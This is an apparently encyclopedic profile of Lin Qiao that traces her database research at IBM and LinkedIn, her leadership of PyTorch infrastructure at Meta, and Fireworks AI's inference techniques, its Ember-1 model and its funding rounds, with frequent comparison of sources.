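# Lin Qiao: from PyTorch at Meta to chief executive of Fireworks AI

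## Education and database engineering at IBM and LinkedIn

Lin Qiao is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Fireworks AI, a company that runs and adapts openly downloadable AI models for other businesses. She studied at Fudan University in Shanghai and earned a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. She joined IBM in 2003 and LinkedIn in August 2011, moved to Meta in July 2015 and co-founded Fireworks in 2022. The IBM and LinkedIn dates are less firm than the others because each has only one source. The 2003 date comes from Data Council's *Lin Qiao*, a conference biography, and the August 2011 date comes from Humantic AI's *Lin Qiao*, a commercial profile meant for salespeople. There is no doubt that she worked for both companies, since Wikipedia's *Draft:Lin Qiao* cites Bloomberg's reporting for her work at IBM's Almaden research laboratory and at LinkedIn.

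### Terms used in her later work

Since 2015, Qiao has worked on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters using data until the model performs a task. Inference runs the trained model to produce outputs for users, and each request adds to its cost. Engineers define, train and run neural networks in a deep-learning framework, such as PyTorch or Caffe2, so they do not have to rewrite the underlying mathematics and hardware code for each model.

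Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers bill by the token. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (or "open model") and run it on any machines they choose. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specific set of data, such as a company's past support conversations. Fireworks calls open models fine-tuned for one company's data and tasks "specialized intelligence."

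Annualized revenue scales recent revenue up to a full year, so a company that took in $10 million last month has annualized revenue of $120 million even if it took in almost nothing in the eleven months before. A post-money valuation is the value investors put on a company in a funding round, including the new money. A company that raises $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $10 billion was valued at $9 billion before the round.

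### Degrees and doctoral research

TWIML's *Lin Qiao*, a speaker profile from a machine-learning podcast, lists bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from Fudan and the doctorate from Santa Barbara. 智东西's *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, lists the same three degrees. Neither gives the years, and none of her biographies names her thesis or supervisor.

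Her early papers fill part of the gap. The *Lin Qiao* entry in DBLP, the main computer science bibliography, gives the Santa Barbara affiliation but also lists papers on brain scans, power grids and making mango wine, evidently by namesakes. The co-authors make it possible to tell them apart. Between 2002 and 2006, a Lin Qiao published several papers with Divyakant Agrawal and Amr El Abbadi, both professors at Santa Barbara. The papers from 2002 and 2003 deal with data streams, where records arrive continuously and the system must answer questions from a running summary or the most recent data. Those from 2005 and 2006 apply database techniques to managing large storage systems. Judging by the author lists, Agrawal and El Abbadi were probably her doctoral supervisors. According to Data Council, she started at IBM three years before the last of these papers came out, so the doctorate and the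 job probably overlapped.

### IBM: one read of memory for many queries

TWIML lists two posts for Qiao at IBM, advisory software engineer and research staff member, but gives no dates. Her best-documented paper from the period carries the address of IBM's Almaden laboratory in San Jose, California, which places her there by 2008.

*Main-Memory Scan Sharing For Multi-Core CPUs*, which Qiao, Raman and colleagues published in 2008 at VLDB, a leading database conference, starts from a change in hardware. Business-intelligence queries, which total figures such as sales by industry and month, used to spend most of their time waiting for disks. As memory grew, a company's whole dataset could fit in a server's main memory, which removed that wait. Processors then gained more cores, each able to run its own query, but the connection to main memory did not speed up to match. Qiao and her colleagues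 demonstrated the effect on Blink, a compressed in-memory database. When a typical query ran on one core, the processor spent most of its cycles computing, but when the query used all eight of the server's cores, access to main memory became the bottleneck.

Their solution was to read the data once and use it for several queries. Data must pass through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, before a core can work on it. Under conventional scheduling, each core takes one query and goes through the entire table, so several queries fetch much the same data separately. In the scheme that Qiao and colleagues named FullSharing, a core fetches one block of rows into the cache and runs every waiting query against that block before fetching the next. This more than doubled throughput (queries finished per second) on batches of identical queries, and it required changes only to Blink's scheduler.

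FullSharing breaks down when too many queries share a read. Each query keeps a table of running totals, with one entry for every group in its answer, and those tables compete with the data for the cache. On the test machine each core had in effect 2 MB of cache. A block of data occupied 400 KB, which left 1.6 MB for totals. At 200 KB per query, eight queries filled the space exactly, and with more than eight throughput fell, because the cores had to keep going back to main memory for the totals. (Queries that discarded nearly all rows escaped the problem, since they rarely touched their totals.)

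The improved version, BatchSharing, divides the queries into batches small enough to fit. To do so it has to predict how much cache a query will need before running it, and the obvious measure, the number of groups in the answer, is hard to estimate from a sample because rare groups may never turn up. Qiao and colleagues estimated something easier: the number of groups that account for most of the traffic, 80% of it in their prototype. The system samples rows that pass the query's filters and calculates

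coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n,

where n is the number of sampled rows and f₁ is the number of groups that have appeared exactly once. If 150 groups have appeared once in a sample of 1,000 rows, the groups seen so far cover roughly 85% of the traffic, and the system can take their number as its estimate. The formula goes back to Alan Turing. Samples of fewer than 100,000 rows were enough, and Blink could scan one in under five milliseconds.

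Once every query has an estimate, the scheduler sorts them from largest to smallest and puts each into the first batch with room for it. The estimates in a batch can total at most the cache size minus the block size. All the queries in a batch finish together, so a quick one could end up waiting for a slow one. For fairness, the scheduler therefore combines queries only when their expected running times differ by less than a set factor. It also gives each batch processor time in proportion to its number of queries, and limits how long a new query can wait for a place. With a factor of 1.25, throughput was 12% lower than with a factor of 2, but still twice that of conventional scheduling.

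Qiao and colleagues ran their tests on a customer's table of 28 million rows, which Blink compressed from 25 GB to 2.8 GB. The server had two four-core Intel Xeon processors and 16 GB of memory. Going from one core to eight multiplied throughput by 2.9 under conventional scheduling and by 7 under BatchSharing. BatchSharing fell short of an eightfold gain because Blink could not divide some steps among cores, such as parsing queries and merging the final totals. In mixed workloads of 100 queries, BatchSharing outperformed the other schemes by up to a factor of 2.5, with smaller gains when more of the queries needed large tables of totals.

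The gains are large, but they come from one server, one customer's data and a database that merges its tables in advance so that each query is a plain scan. Qiao and colleagues expected the results to carry over to other in-memory databases but did not test any. They also noted that chips with many more cores would have less cache per core. Language-model inference has a related limit. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so serving software handles many users' requests in one pass to share each read among them.

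Qiao is listed first among the paper's five authors, out of alphabetical order, which in computer science usually marks the main contributor. Haas, Qiao and colleagues are also listed as inventors on an IBM patent application for running batches of queries against a shared block of data. DBScholar's *Lin Qiao*, which covers only database research and includes no papers by other people with her name, counts 33 citations of the scan-sharing paper, more than for any of her five other papers there.

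### Joins on compressed data

Blink merged tables in advance to avoid joins, which match rows in one table with rows in another, such as orders with the customers who placed them. A general-purpose database cannot rely on merging tables in advance. *Joins on Encoded and Partitioned Data* (Lee, with Qiao and 17 others, 2014) examines how to perform joins without first decompressing the data.

This compression replaces each distinct value in a column with a short code from a dictionary, so "Germany" might become 3. Databases had long used compression to save storage, but restoring the original values whenever a query needed them took processor time. Much of that work is unnecessary, because an engine looking for German customers can look up the code for Germany once and then search for 3s. Blink already worked this way, and because it assigned codes in the order of the values, it could also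 test ranges, such as dates before a certain day, using only the codes.

Joins are harder because the two columns may have different dictionaries. Germany could be 3 in the customer table and 11 in the orders table. Lee and colleagues found it better to choose the compression for each column independently than to make the codes match with a common dictionary. The engine then has to translate one column's codes into the other's before comparing them, but it can delay decompression until late in the query, when fewer rows remain.

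It is hard to tell how much of this was Qiao's work. AI Engineer's *Lin Qiao*, a conference biography, says that she worked at Almaden on the query engine of BLU, the IBM database technology that grew out of Blink. The joins paper supports a connection, but it appeared about three years after she had left for LinkedIn, and its author list is alphabetical after the first name, so her place in it doesn't show how much she contributed. Her part in Blink is better documented. DBLP lists her as a co-author of Blink papers from 2008, 2011 and 2012, alongside the same Almaden colleagues.

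### LinkedIn: Espresso

Humantic AI says Qiao worked at LinkedIn from August 2011 to July 2015. It lists her as a staff software engineer until August 2013 and as tech lead and manager for the whole period. The end date is consistent with TWIML's date for her arrival at Meta.

At IBM she had dealt with a few heavy queries that each read a whole table. A social network like LinkedIn has to answer an enormous number of small requests, each for a message, a profile or a page, and no single machine can hold all the data or handle all the traffic. Traditional relational databases allow elaborate queries but are difficult to spread over many machines, while simple key-value stores spread easily but do little more than fetch a record by its identifier. LinkedIn ran a key-value store, Voldemort, and built Espresso for data that needed more than simple lookups.

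Espresso stores documents, which are records with a nested structure, across many machines, and lets applications query them by more than just an identifier. It gives up the most complex queries so that it can grow by adding machines. Its copies of the data have timeline consistency, which means that a copy may lag behind the original but goes through the same changes in the same order. This matters because, according to Database of Databases' *Espresso*, the system is the primary store for services including LinkedIn's company pages and InMail messages, and holds the authoritative version from which other systems take their data.

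Qiao is listed first among 27 authors on the 2013 paper about Espresso at SIGMOD, the other leading database conference. She probably did not originate Espresso. She and other LinkedIn engineers were already describing it in print in 2012, within about a year of her arrival, which suggests that the project was under way when she joined. AI Engineer says she "helped develop" it, which fits the record.

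### LinkedIn: Gobblin

Companies usually analyse their data on separate systems from the ones that serve users. LinkedIn did so in Hadoop, open-source software that stores and processes large datasets across many machines, and had to load data into it from many sources. If engineers write a separate loading program for each source, they also have to maintain separate ways of recovering from failures, checking for errors and recording what has been loaded. Gobblin put those common tasks into one framework. According to Apache Gobblin's documentation, it loads data from different sources through the same machinery and manages the descriptions of all those sources in one place. To add a source, an engineer writes an adaptor for it, and the framework handles the rest.

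Qiao set out the framework's design in *Gobblin*, a talk at the QCon conference in San Francisco. Engineers could run Gobblin by itself or on a Hadoop cluster and load data in scheduled batches or continuously. The framework measured the data as they passed through and had built-in quality checks, so a faulty feed could show up before analysts relied on it. Developers could assemble a sequence of loading and transformation steps in a simple language or a graphical interface, and others could reuse their adaptors. Apache Gobblin's *Gobblin Talks and Tech Blogs* dates the talk to 5 November 2014 and lists nothing earlier; a LinkedIn blog post followed on 25 November.

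The evidence for a leading role is stronger here. Qiao gave that first talk and is listed first among 11 authors on the 2015 VLDB paper *Gobblin: Unifying Data Ingestion for Hadoop*. Her speaker biographies also describe broader work on LinkedIn's whole data lifecycle, the handling of data from collection to deletion. Data Council says she "built" the company's platform for it, and AI Engineer says she eventually led that work for analytics. These biographies are the only sources for both claims, and a platform of that size would have been the work of a team.

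LinkedIn open-sourced Gobblin in 2015, and a user meetup that November included talks on how NerdWallet and Intel were using it. The project entered the Apache Software Foundation's incubator, a trial stage for new projects, in February 2017. Gilbane's *Apache announces Apache Gobblin as a Top-Level Project* (2021) reported its promotion to full status. By then, Gobblin was handling hundreds of terabytes and thousands of datasets a day. Qiao had left LinkedIn more than five years earlier, and other engineers had carried the project through most of that growth.

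## Leading PyTorch and AI infrastructure at Meta

Qiao worked at Meta (Facebook until October 2021) from July 2015 to September 2022. According to TWIML, she was a senior director of engineering there and led more than 300 engineers who built AI frameworks and platforms, notably Caffe2 and PyTorch. The MAD Podcast's *Why This Ex-Meta Leader is Rethinking AI Infrastructure* (2025) also says she managed several hundred engineers when she decided to leave. She may have held the senior title only towards the end, since Facebook (2021) quoted her that June as "Engineering Director".

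### PyTorch's creators

Qiao later led the organisation around PyTorch, but other people invented it. Soumith Chintala, one of its creators, described its history in a 2023 blog post, *PyTorch's design origins*. PyTorch grew out of Torch7, an older framework whose users programmed in Lua. In early 2016 Meta's AI research laboratory had about three people working on Torch7: Chintala, Gregory Chanan and Trevor Killeen. Chintala took on Adam Paszke as an intern to build a modern successor in Python, and Sam Gross joined full time. Chainer, a framework from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, strongly influenced the new design, and Zeming Lin joined because he loved it. Natalia Gimelshein and Adam Lerer helped part-time. The group reused Torch7's low-level mathematical code, wrote the rest from scratch and launched PyTorch in January 2017.

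*PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019), which describes the finished design, lists 21 authors, and Qiao is not one of them. She did not do all the management either. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) counted managing the project among his own jobs, along with designing it and working with hundreds of people to turn it into a product.

### Why research code was slow to deploy

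Researchers liked PyTorch because it runs each operation as soon as the Python program reaches it. They can pause a model halfway, print an intermediate result and use ordinary loops and conditions. Many earlier frameworks, including Caffe and TensorFlow, first build a graph, a complete plan of the operations and the data passing between them, and then run it repeatedly. Graphs are harder to write and debug, but software can inspect and improve the whole plan before anything runs. Paszke and colleagues thought it acceptable to lose 10% of speed for a much simpler tool.

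That trade looks worse on a company's servers. Suppose a model doubles a million numbers and then adds one to each. If the chip runs the two operations separately, it writes a million results to memory and reads them all back for the addition. A compiler that has the whole graph can fuse the two steps, so the chip does both before writing each result, which halves the memory traffic. PyTorch's *The road to 1.0* (2018) listed fusion among the things production users needed, along with low-precision arithmetic and a way to run models without Python on phones and inside C++ programs. All of these require knowing the computation in advance, but PyTorch ran each operation as it reached it, without first building the whole graph.

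Meta ran its products on Caffe2, its own graph-based framework. Engineers had to translate a researcher's PyTorch code or trained model into Caffe2 before it could reach users. Facebook's *Announcing PyTorch 1.0 for both research and production*, from May 2018, described this manual work as slow and error-prone.

### Three tools into one

Qiao gave her account of what followed in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Fireworks Founder Lin Qiao on How Fast Inference and Small Models Will Benefit Businesses*. When she started, she said, Meta had three frameworks: Caffe2 for mobile, ONNX for servers and PyTorch for research. She brought the three teams together, but they could not agree on a single design. They then tried to "zip" PyTorch's front end, in which researchers write models, to Caffe2's back end, which runs them. Nobody had designed the two to fit together, and joining them proved harder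 than building a framework from scratch. So the engineers kept PyTorch's front end and rebuilt the back end. The result was TorchScript, which she equates with PyTorch 1.0.

The 2018 posts support the outline but not all the details. In May 2018 Caffe2 was running on Facebook's servers as well as on more than a billion phones, so it was not just the mobile tool. ONNX was a file format for moving models between frameworks. Facebook had created it with other companies to make the step from PyTorch to Caffe2 easier.

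The order of events also differs from Qiao's account, in which TorchScript was the remedy for a failed attempt to join the frameworks. On 2 May 2018 Caffe2 (2018) announced that the two projects, which had merged their code repositories a month earlier, would combine PyTorch's front end with Caffe2's back end. Caffe2's engine for running models was to stay mostly intact. PyTorch's roadmap of the same day already described the compiler that became TorchScript, and the team expected it to draw on Caffe2's optimisations. TorchScript was thus part of the attempt to join the frameworks. In October 2018 Facebook still described the preview of PyTorch 1.0 as combining PyTorch's flexibility with Caffe2's production capabilities. The stable version followed in December, according to Facebook's *PyTorch adds new dev tools* (2019).

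Chintala (2022) wrote in *Decisions and Pivots* that the decision to merge PyTorch and Caffe2 was his ("I made the call"). PyTorch was short of money, and critics dismissed it as a toy unfit for production. Caffe2 offered a much larger team and steadier funding. In return, only Facebook's engineers could complete the final step of adding a change to the code, which he knew would annoy outside contributors for years. Joining the teams took from 2018 to 2020, and Chintala thought it was more a social problem than a technical one. His account and Qiao's are compatible if he made the decision for the open-source project while she ran the combined organisation inside the company.

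### Tracing and scripting

TorchScript had to recover a graph from Python code that had never contained one. PyTorch offered two methods, and a function with a single condition is enough to show the difference:

```python
def f(x):
    if x > 0:
        return 2 * x
    return -x
```

Tracing runs the function once on an example and records the PyTorch operations it performs. If the example is 3, Python checks the condition and takes the first branch, and PyTorch records one multiplication by 2. The recording omits the condition because Python handled it. If an engineer later runs the recording on −5, it returns −10, although the original function returns 5.

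Scripting compiles the function's source code, so the graph contains the comparison and both branches, and an input of −5 gives 5. Similarly, if a model loops over the words of a sentence and is traced with a five-word example, the trace contains five copies of the loop's contents and is fixed at that length, while the scripted version keeps the loop.

Scripting accepts only part of the Python language, so researchers had to rewrite code that used the rest. Tracing accepts almost any style of code and is safe for models without conditions or loops that depend on the data. Users could mix the two, for instance by tracing 90% of a model and scripting the one component with a branch in it.

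In January 2022, Chintala said TorchScript had been "a rough ride". People wanted to use most or all of Python. The team had concentrated on exporting models instead of making them run faster, and he thought a tenfold gain in speed would have given users a reason to accept the restrictions. Meanwhile, rival compilers pulled ahead. By the time of his comments, the team was splitting TorchScript into separate parts, and PyTorch 2.0 later introduced a new compiler designed to work with users' existing models.

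Qiao concludes that "simplicity scales". This fits PyTorch's front end, which became popular with researchers and which the company then built everything else around, but less so TorchScript, which required researchers to learn a second, narrower way of writing models. Chintala nonetheless credited the production work with bringing PyTorch to self-driving cars, mobile apps and recommendation systems.

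### From six months to five years

Qiao and her colleagues expected to replace Meta's other frameworks in six months, thinking they were swapping one software library for another. She says it took five years because they had to rebuild everything around the library.

Loading data was one part of it, since expensive chips sit idle when training examples arrive too slowly. Another was distributed training, which divides the work among many machines and keeps their results consistent. According to Chintala, Paszke and three fellow undergraduates had written PyTorch's first distributed training software as a class project. Models at Meta's scale needed far more. PyTorch also fell short at inference, and Chintala called its performance on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, "horrendous". Researchers had not noticed, but Meta's products depended on CPUs.

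Then engineers had to move the models themselves. For each one, they compared the PyTorch and Caffe2 versions for speed and correctness, tested on stored data and live traffic, and often retrained the model. The comparisons alone could take a few weeks. At three weeks each, a thousand models would take one engineer about 60 years. Each product team chose its own schedule, and some replaced their old systems instead of converting them.

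By June 2021, more than a year into the company-wide migration, Facebook had over 1,700 PyTorch models serving users. PyTorch also accounted for 93% of its new training models for identifying and analysing content. Instagram's recommendation models, some as large as 10 terabytes, now took weeks or days to train instead of months. Models that pick out people in phone video ran inference 14% faster and loaded 24% faster. Facebook published these figures in a post promoting the switch and did not explain how it made the comparisons.

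Qiao's five years evidently include both the building and the migration. She left in September 2022, so they began in 2017, before Facebook announced the merger.

Qiao says that by the time she left in 2022, the system was handling more than five trillion inferences a day. That averages about 58 million a second. Meta published the same daily figure in *How PyTorch unlocks AI research and productization at scale* (2025) and said the work was spread over 50 data centres, but this does not confirm the figure for 2022.

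Older company figures are far higher. Facebook said in May 2018 that Caffe2 made more than 200 trillion predictions a day, and a Facebook engineering manager gave a figure of more than 400 trillion in the talk *From Research to Production with PyTorch* (Smith, 2019). The older figures probably use a different unit, since Meta's use of AI is unlikely to have fallen by a factor of 80. When a recommendation system ranks 150 posts for someone's feed, an engineer could count that as one inference or 150 predictions. Neither Qiao nor the company defined the terms when giving these numbers, so the numbers can't be used to work out how fast usage grew.

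### Hardware for inference

Two papers from 2021 list Qiao as an author and describe the infrastructure in more detail. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a machine designed in response to the company's growing costs, after the number of servers it used for inference had risen five- to sevenfold in two years. The machine has one CPU and six accelerator cards, which carry chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Each card has 16 GB of memory, draws about 13 watts and performs 30 to 45 trillion low-precision operations a second. The switch that connects the cards draws another 13 watts, so together they use about 91 watts and have 96 GB of memory.

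The engineers designed much of this system around the recommendation models, which still ran on Caffe2 while the others on these machines used PyTorch. These models contain more than 100 billion parameters, mostly in huge tables from which the model looks up a few rows for each request. At one byte each, the parameters would take up more than 100 GB, so the engineers stored some of them in half a byte and divided the tables among the six cards. Each card looks up its share of the rows for a request, and one card collects the results and does the remaining arithmetic. Meanwhile, the cards look up rows for the next request. Giving about a third of each card's cores to lookups kept the two stages in balance. The cards also send results to one another without involving the CPU, which cut traffic over the machine's internal connections by more than half.

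With this machine, Facebook could serve a recommendation model with five times the computation and twice the parameters of its existing ones, and still rank 150 to 180 items within a limit of 100 milliseconds. An image model with 15 times the computation and a language model with six times also met their limits. Anderson and colleagues wrote that CPUs could not run such models "easily or efficiently", but they did not report testing the same models on GPUs, the graphics chips that now dominate AI work.

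Fixed graphs were a problem here too, because the accelerator required the size of every input in advance and sentences vary in length. The engineers compiled separate copies of the language model for inputs of 32, 64, 128 and 512 tokens, and padded each sentence to fit one of them. They also processed requests together. Handling four images at once instead of one raised the throughput of one image model by 60 to 80%, partly because the images shared memory reads, as in Qiao's work at IBM.

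The paper has about 114 authors, and Qiao is fourth from the end, among five final names that are out of alphabetical order. The same five names end the author list of *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021), by Dheevatsa Mudigere, Yuchen Hao and colleagues. Computer scientists often list senior leaders last, so both papers are better evidence of what her organisation built than of her own engineering.

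### An independent foundation

On 12 September 2022, the month Qiao left, Meta handed PyTorch to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) listed governing board members from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. Several of these companies compete, and all had an interest in a framework that no single company controlled. By then, about 2,400 people had contributed to PyTorch.

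The board took over business matters, while the maintainers responsible for each part of the code continued to make technical decisions. Chintala, who announced the move in PyTorch (2022), wrote that maintainers often held their positions as individuals and not as employees of a particular company. He also mentioned a conversation with Qiao and two other colleagues for PyTorch's fifth anniversary that January, but did not connect her with the decision to create the foundation.

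Much of the industry has since adopted PyTorch as a common base. In 2025 Meta said PyTorch accounted for 63% of training models and 70% of research implementations, but did not explain how it counted. The PyTorch Foundation now also hosts other projects, including vLLM, which serves language models, and Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines. PyTorch Foundation (2026) reported nine new members between December 2025 and February 2026.

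More than 3,500 people attended PyTorch's North American conference in San Jose in October 2026. Around the time of the conference, PyTorch (2026) announced software that lets PyTorch run natively on Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. Google developed its version with Meta. Moving a model to Google's chips may only require changing the device name in the code, but engineers who want full speed may still have to rework the model's operations and how they divide it among chips.

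## Founding, product and funding of Fireworks AI

Qiao and six co-founders started Fireworks in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She explained why two years later in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Compound AI + Open Source will beat Closed AI*. She said that Meta had "no software, no hardware, no team" when it turned to AI, and that through PyTorch she had since met many companies in the same position. These companies lacked Meta's budget and engineers. Bordeaux (2026) adds in *Fireworks AI*, a profile of the company, that such businesses could often obtain a capable model but struggled to run it quickly and cheaply enough for a live product.

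The founders first planned a "PyTorch cloud", a hosted service for all kinds of PyTorch programs. After ChatGPT came out, the potential customers Qiao was interviewing started asking for help with generative AI. The founders decided to specialise in it, partly because generative models already ran on PyTorch. The new models also changed who the customer was. Previously, a company that wanted its own AI had to hire specialists, prepare data and train a model from scratch. Now an application developer could send a request to an existing model without knowing what framework it used. Fireworks therefore copied the format of OpenAI's interface so that developers could switch to Fireworks with few changes to their programs. It opened its platform to the public in August 2023.

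The founders also chose inference over training. Qiao argued that training grows with the number of researchers, while inference grows with the number of people using the products, which could eventually be everyone in the world. She repeated this argument to Se in 2025, in *Why Product-Market Fit Can Bankrupt a GenAI Startup*. It applies better to the number of requests than to spending, since, as she acknowledged, a single training run can cost a great deal. Fireworks later added training services because its customers needed them to adapt models.

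### The seven founders

Fireworks AI (2025) describes the company as "founded by the team behind PyTorch". That fits four of the seven founders, including Qiao. According to Fireworks AI's *Meet the Founding Team*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov was a core maintainer of PyTorch, James Reed worked on its compiler and Dmytro Ivchenko led its use for ranking, which means ordering posts or adverts. Of the other three, Benny Chen led infrastructure for Meta's advertising, Pawel Garbacki led core machine learning for its news feed, and Chenyu Zhao came from Google. According to 智东西, Zhao spent about nine years there and managed some 50 engineers working on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for machine learning. Dzhulgakov became chief technology officer of Fireworks AI.

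20VC (2026), a podcast whose fund has invested in Fireworks, describes Qiao as part of PyTorch's "founding team", but neither she nor any of her co-founders appears in Chintala's account of how the framework began.

### What Fireworks sells

Fireworks runs models for its customers and charges for use. *Fireworks AI*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, sets out the prices. Customers of the "serverless" service share GPUs and pay by the token. Those with heavy or steady traffic can reserve GPUs and pay for the time. Fireworks charges a set rate per training token for ordinary fine-tuning and per GPU-hour for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model makes repeated attempts at a task and a program scores them.

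Fireworks rents all its GPUs from more than a dozen cloud providers in over 20 regions, according to *Fireworks*, a post by Dholakia, Feinstein and Bondy, partners at Bessemer, one of its investors. Its software gets more tokens out of each chip, and the company adds capacity when traffic rises and moves it elsewhere when a data centre fails. A newer product, Nexus, chooses a model for each request according to the task, the cost and how soon the user needs an answer.

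Qiao told Se that high running costs can ruin a popular AI product. Some companies had waiting lists of millions but could not admit everyone without running out of money. An additional user of ordinary software costs the company almost nothing, but a company that runs an AI application pays for GPU time whenever someone uses it.

### How to make a token cheaper

Batching lowers the cost per token by serving several users with each read of the model's parameters. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, or 70 GB, and runs on a chip that has 80 GB of memory, reads 3,500 GB a second and costs $3 an hour to rent. The chip must read all the parameters to produce one token, which takes 20 milliseconds. One user therefore gets 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour, at a cost of $16.67 per million. If the chip serves 32 users together, each read produces 32 tokens, and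 the cost falls to 52 cents per million. Qiao's work at IBM used the same kind of shared read.

Memory also limits this sharing. The chip must store intermediate results for every conversation and has only 10 GB left for them, or about 0.3 GB per user. The chip must also read these results, so the real saving is somewhat smaller than the example suggests.

Quantization stores each parameter at lower precision. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 35 GB, the chip reads them in 10 milliseconds, and the cost halves again to 26 cents. The space for each conversation grows from 0.3 GB to 1.4 GB. But rounding the parameters can make the model's answers worse. In 2024, Latent Space's hosts asked Qiao about a dispute with competitors over Fireworks' use of quantization.

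The largest models have to be split because they do not fit on one chip, but splitting can also help with smaller ones. If two chips each hold half of the original 70 GB, they can read their halves at the same time, so every user gets an answer sooner, although exchanging results between the chips takes up some of the time saved. The company pays for two chips but stores only one copy of the model. That leaves 90 GB for conversations, enough for 288 of the size above, compared with 64 if each chip held its own copy. 何 (2026) reported in *AI基礎設施新創獲15億美元巨額融資 估值衝上175億美元* that Fireworks offers customers who train models four ways of dividing the work, each suited to different kinds of model.

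Fine-tuning creates another problem, because a customer may want a separate version of a model for each of its own clients. A thousand full copies of the example model would take up 70,000 GB. A LoRA adapter avoids the copying by leaving the original parameters alone and adding a small correction. Where the model has a table W of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers, fine-tuning produces two thin tables, B (8,192 × 16) and A (16 × 8,192), and the model calculates with

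W + BA.

B and A together contain 1/256 as many numbers as W. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole model would need about 0.27 GB, and a thousand adapters plus one shared base model would need about 343 GB. Requests for different versions can also share each read of the base model. Cresta, which makes software for call centres, runs thousands of adapters on one model this way. Bordeaux says Cresta reported costs up to 100 times lower than GPT-4's on some work, though part of that gap must come from using a smaller model.

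Fireworks also saves the results of processing text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, and reuses them. In speculative decoding, a fast method predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The code editor Cursor reported about 1,000 tokens a second with this technique, 13 times the speed of a standard 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Speculative decoding suits code editing well because much of the new file is the same as the old one and so is easy to predict.

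The best combination depends on the customer's traffic. Qiao compares the company's optimizer to the one in a database, which looks for the fastest way to run each query. Fireworks' optimizer searches hundreds of thousands of combinations for the best balance of quality, speed and cost. She says it has made inference faster and cut costs by a factor of four to ten. A customer whose system was already efficient would gain less.

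### Ember-1

On 23 September 2026 Fireworks released Ember-1, a version of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 that it had trained to use 40% fewer tokens. Kimi K3 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. This reasoning can account for more than 90% of the tokens it generates, and customers pay for all of them. According to Fireworks AI's *Introducing Ember-1* (2026), customers wanted Kimi K3's coding ability at a lower price, but turning down its reasoning effort worsened the results too much.

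The cost adds up quickly when a model works as an agent, because at each step it re-reads everything it has written so far. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the re-reading. Kimi K3's public price is $15 per million tokens generated and 30 cents per million tokens re-read from storage. An agent that takes 20 steps and writes 10,000 tokens at each would generate 200,000 tokens for $3.00 and re-read 1.9 million for 57 cents. If it wrote 6,000 tokens at each step, the total would fall from $3.57 to $2.14.

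Fireworks trained Ember-1 on mathematics, coding, search, conversation and the use of software tools, with feedback on the results of its attempts. The company wanted to keep the reasoning that helps a model recover from a mistake, such as revisiting an earlier assumption, and to remove repetition and dead ends. The team ran more than 50 training experiments and over 200 evaluations.

Fireworks found that it could shorten the reasoning by 35 to 50% without losing accuracy across seven benchmarks and the live traffic of two customers. It compared Ember-1 with Kimi K3 at low, high and maximum effort, and with closed models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On Bedside Bench, a set of 500 clinical cases from the doctors' network Doximity, no other model tested was both cheaper per case and more accurate than Ember-1. On the other benchmarks with more than 50 questions, Ember-1 was "on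 or near" the boundary formed by the best trade-offs between cost and accuracy.

Fireworks ran the comparisons itself, and Doximity is one of its customers. The live tests are more persuasive than the benchmarks because the requests came from real users, but two customers are a small sample. The announcement's heading, "half the tokens, same answers", also overstates the 40% reduction.

### Four funding rounds

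Fireworks has announced four funding rounds. FinSMEs (2024) reported that Benchmark led the Series A and that its partner Eric Vishria joined the board. Sequoia Capital, which dates its partnership with Qiao to 2022, took part in that round and led the Series B four months later. Bloomberg's *Sequoia, Nvidia Back Startup Fireworks AI at $552 Million Valuation* (2024) and the company's own post, as reported by PYMNTS, both give the Series B valuation as $552 million. The $522 million in SiliconANGLE's *Fireworks AI raises $52M led by Sequoia at $522M valuation* (2024) is probably a typing error.

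The last two valuations are post-money, as the company's law firm, Orrick, confirmed in *Fireworks AI Raises $250 Million Series C at $4 Billion Valuation* (2025) and *Fireworks AI Closes Over $1.5 Billion in Series D Funding* (2026). Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D* (2026) lists 17 investors in the latest round.

| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Source |
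|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Series A | $25 million | About $138 million (implied) | Benchmark | FinSMEs; Bordeaux |
| July 2024 | Series B | $52 million | $552 million | Sequoia Capital | Bloomberg |
| October 2025 | Series C | $250 million | $4 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners, Index Ventures, Evantic | Fireworks AI; Orrick |
| July 2026 | Series D | $1.505 billion | $17.5 billion | Atreides Management, Index Ventures, TCV | Fireworks AI; Orrick |

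The Series A valuation comes from Qiao's remark that the Series B price was four times the previous one.

Fireworks AI's Series C round included sales of existing shares, which paid the selling shareholders rather than the company. Sacra puts these sales at $20 million and the new money at $230 million. The company's stated total of $327 million raised by then includes both.

In May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $15 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Fireworks AI In Talks for Funding at $15 Billion Valuation* (2026). Two months later they invested at a valuation of $17.5 billion, more than four times that of the Series C. Fireworks said it would spend the money on engineers and computing capacity. Some of it will probably go to Nvidia, which invested in the round and makes many of the chips that Fireworks rents.

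### Tokens and revenue

Most of the growth figures come from Fireworks or from investors with an interest in its success. Index Ventures, one of these investors, published its own figures in *Candid with Index* (2026) on the day of the Series D. Sacra's figures are estimates.

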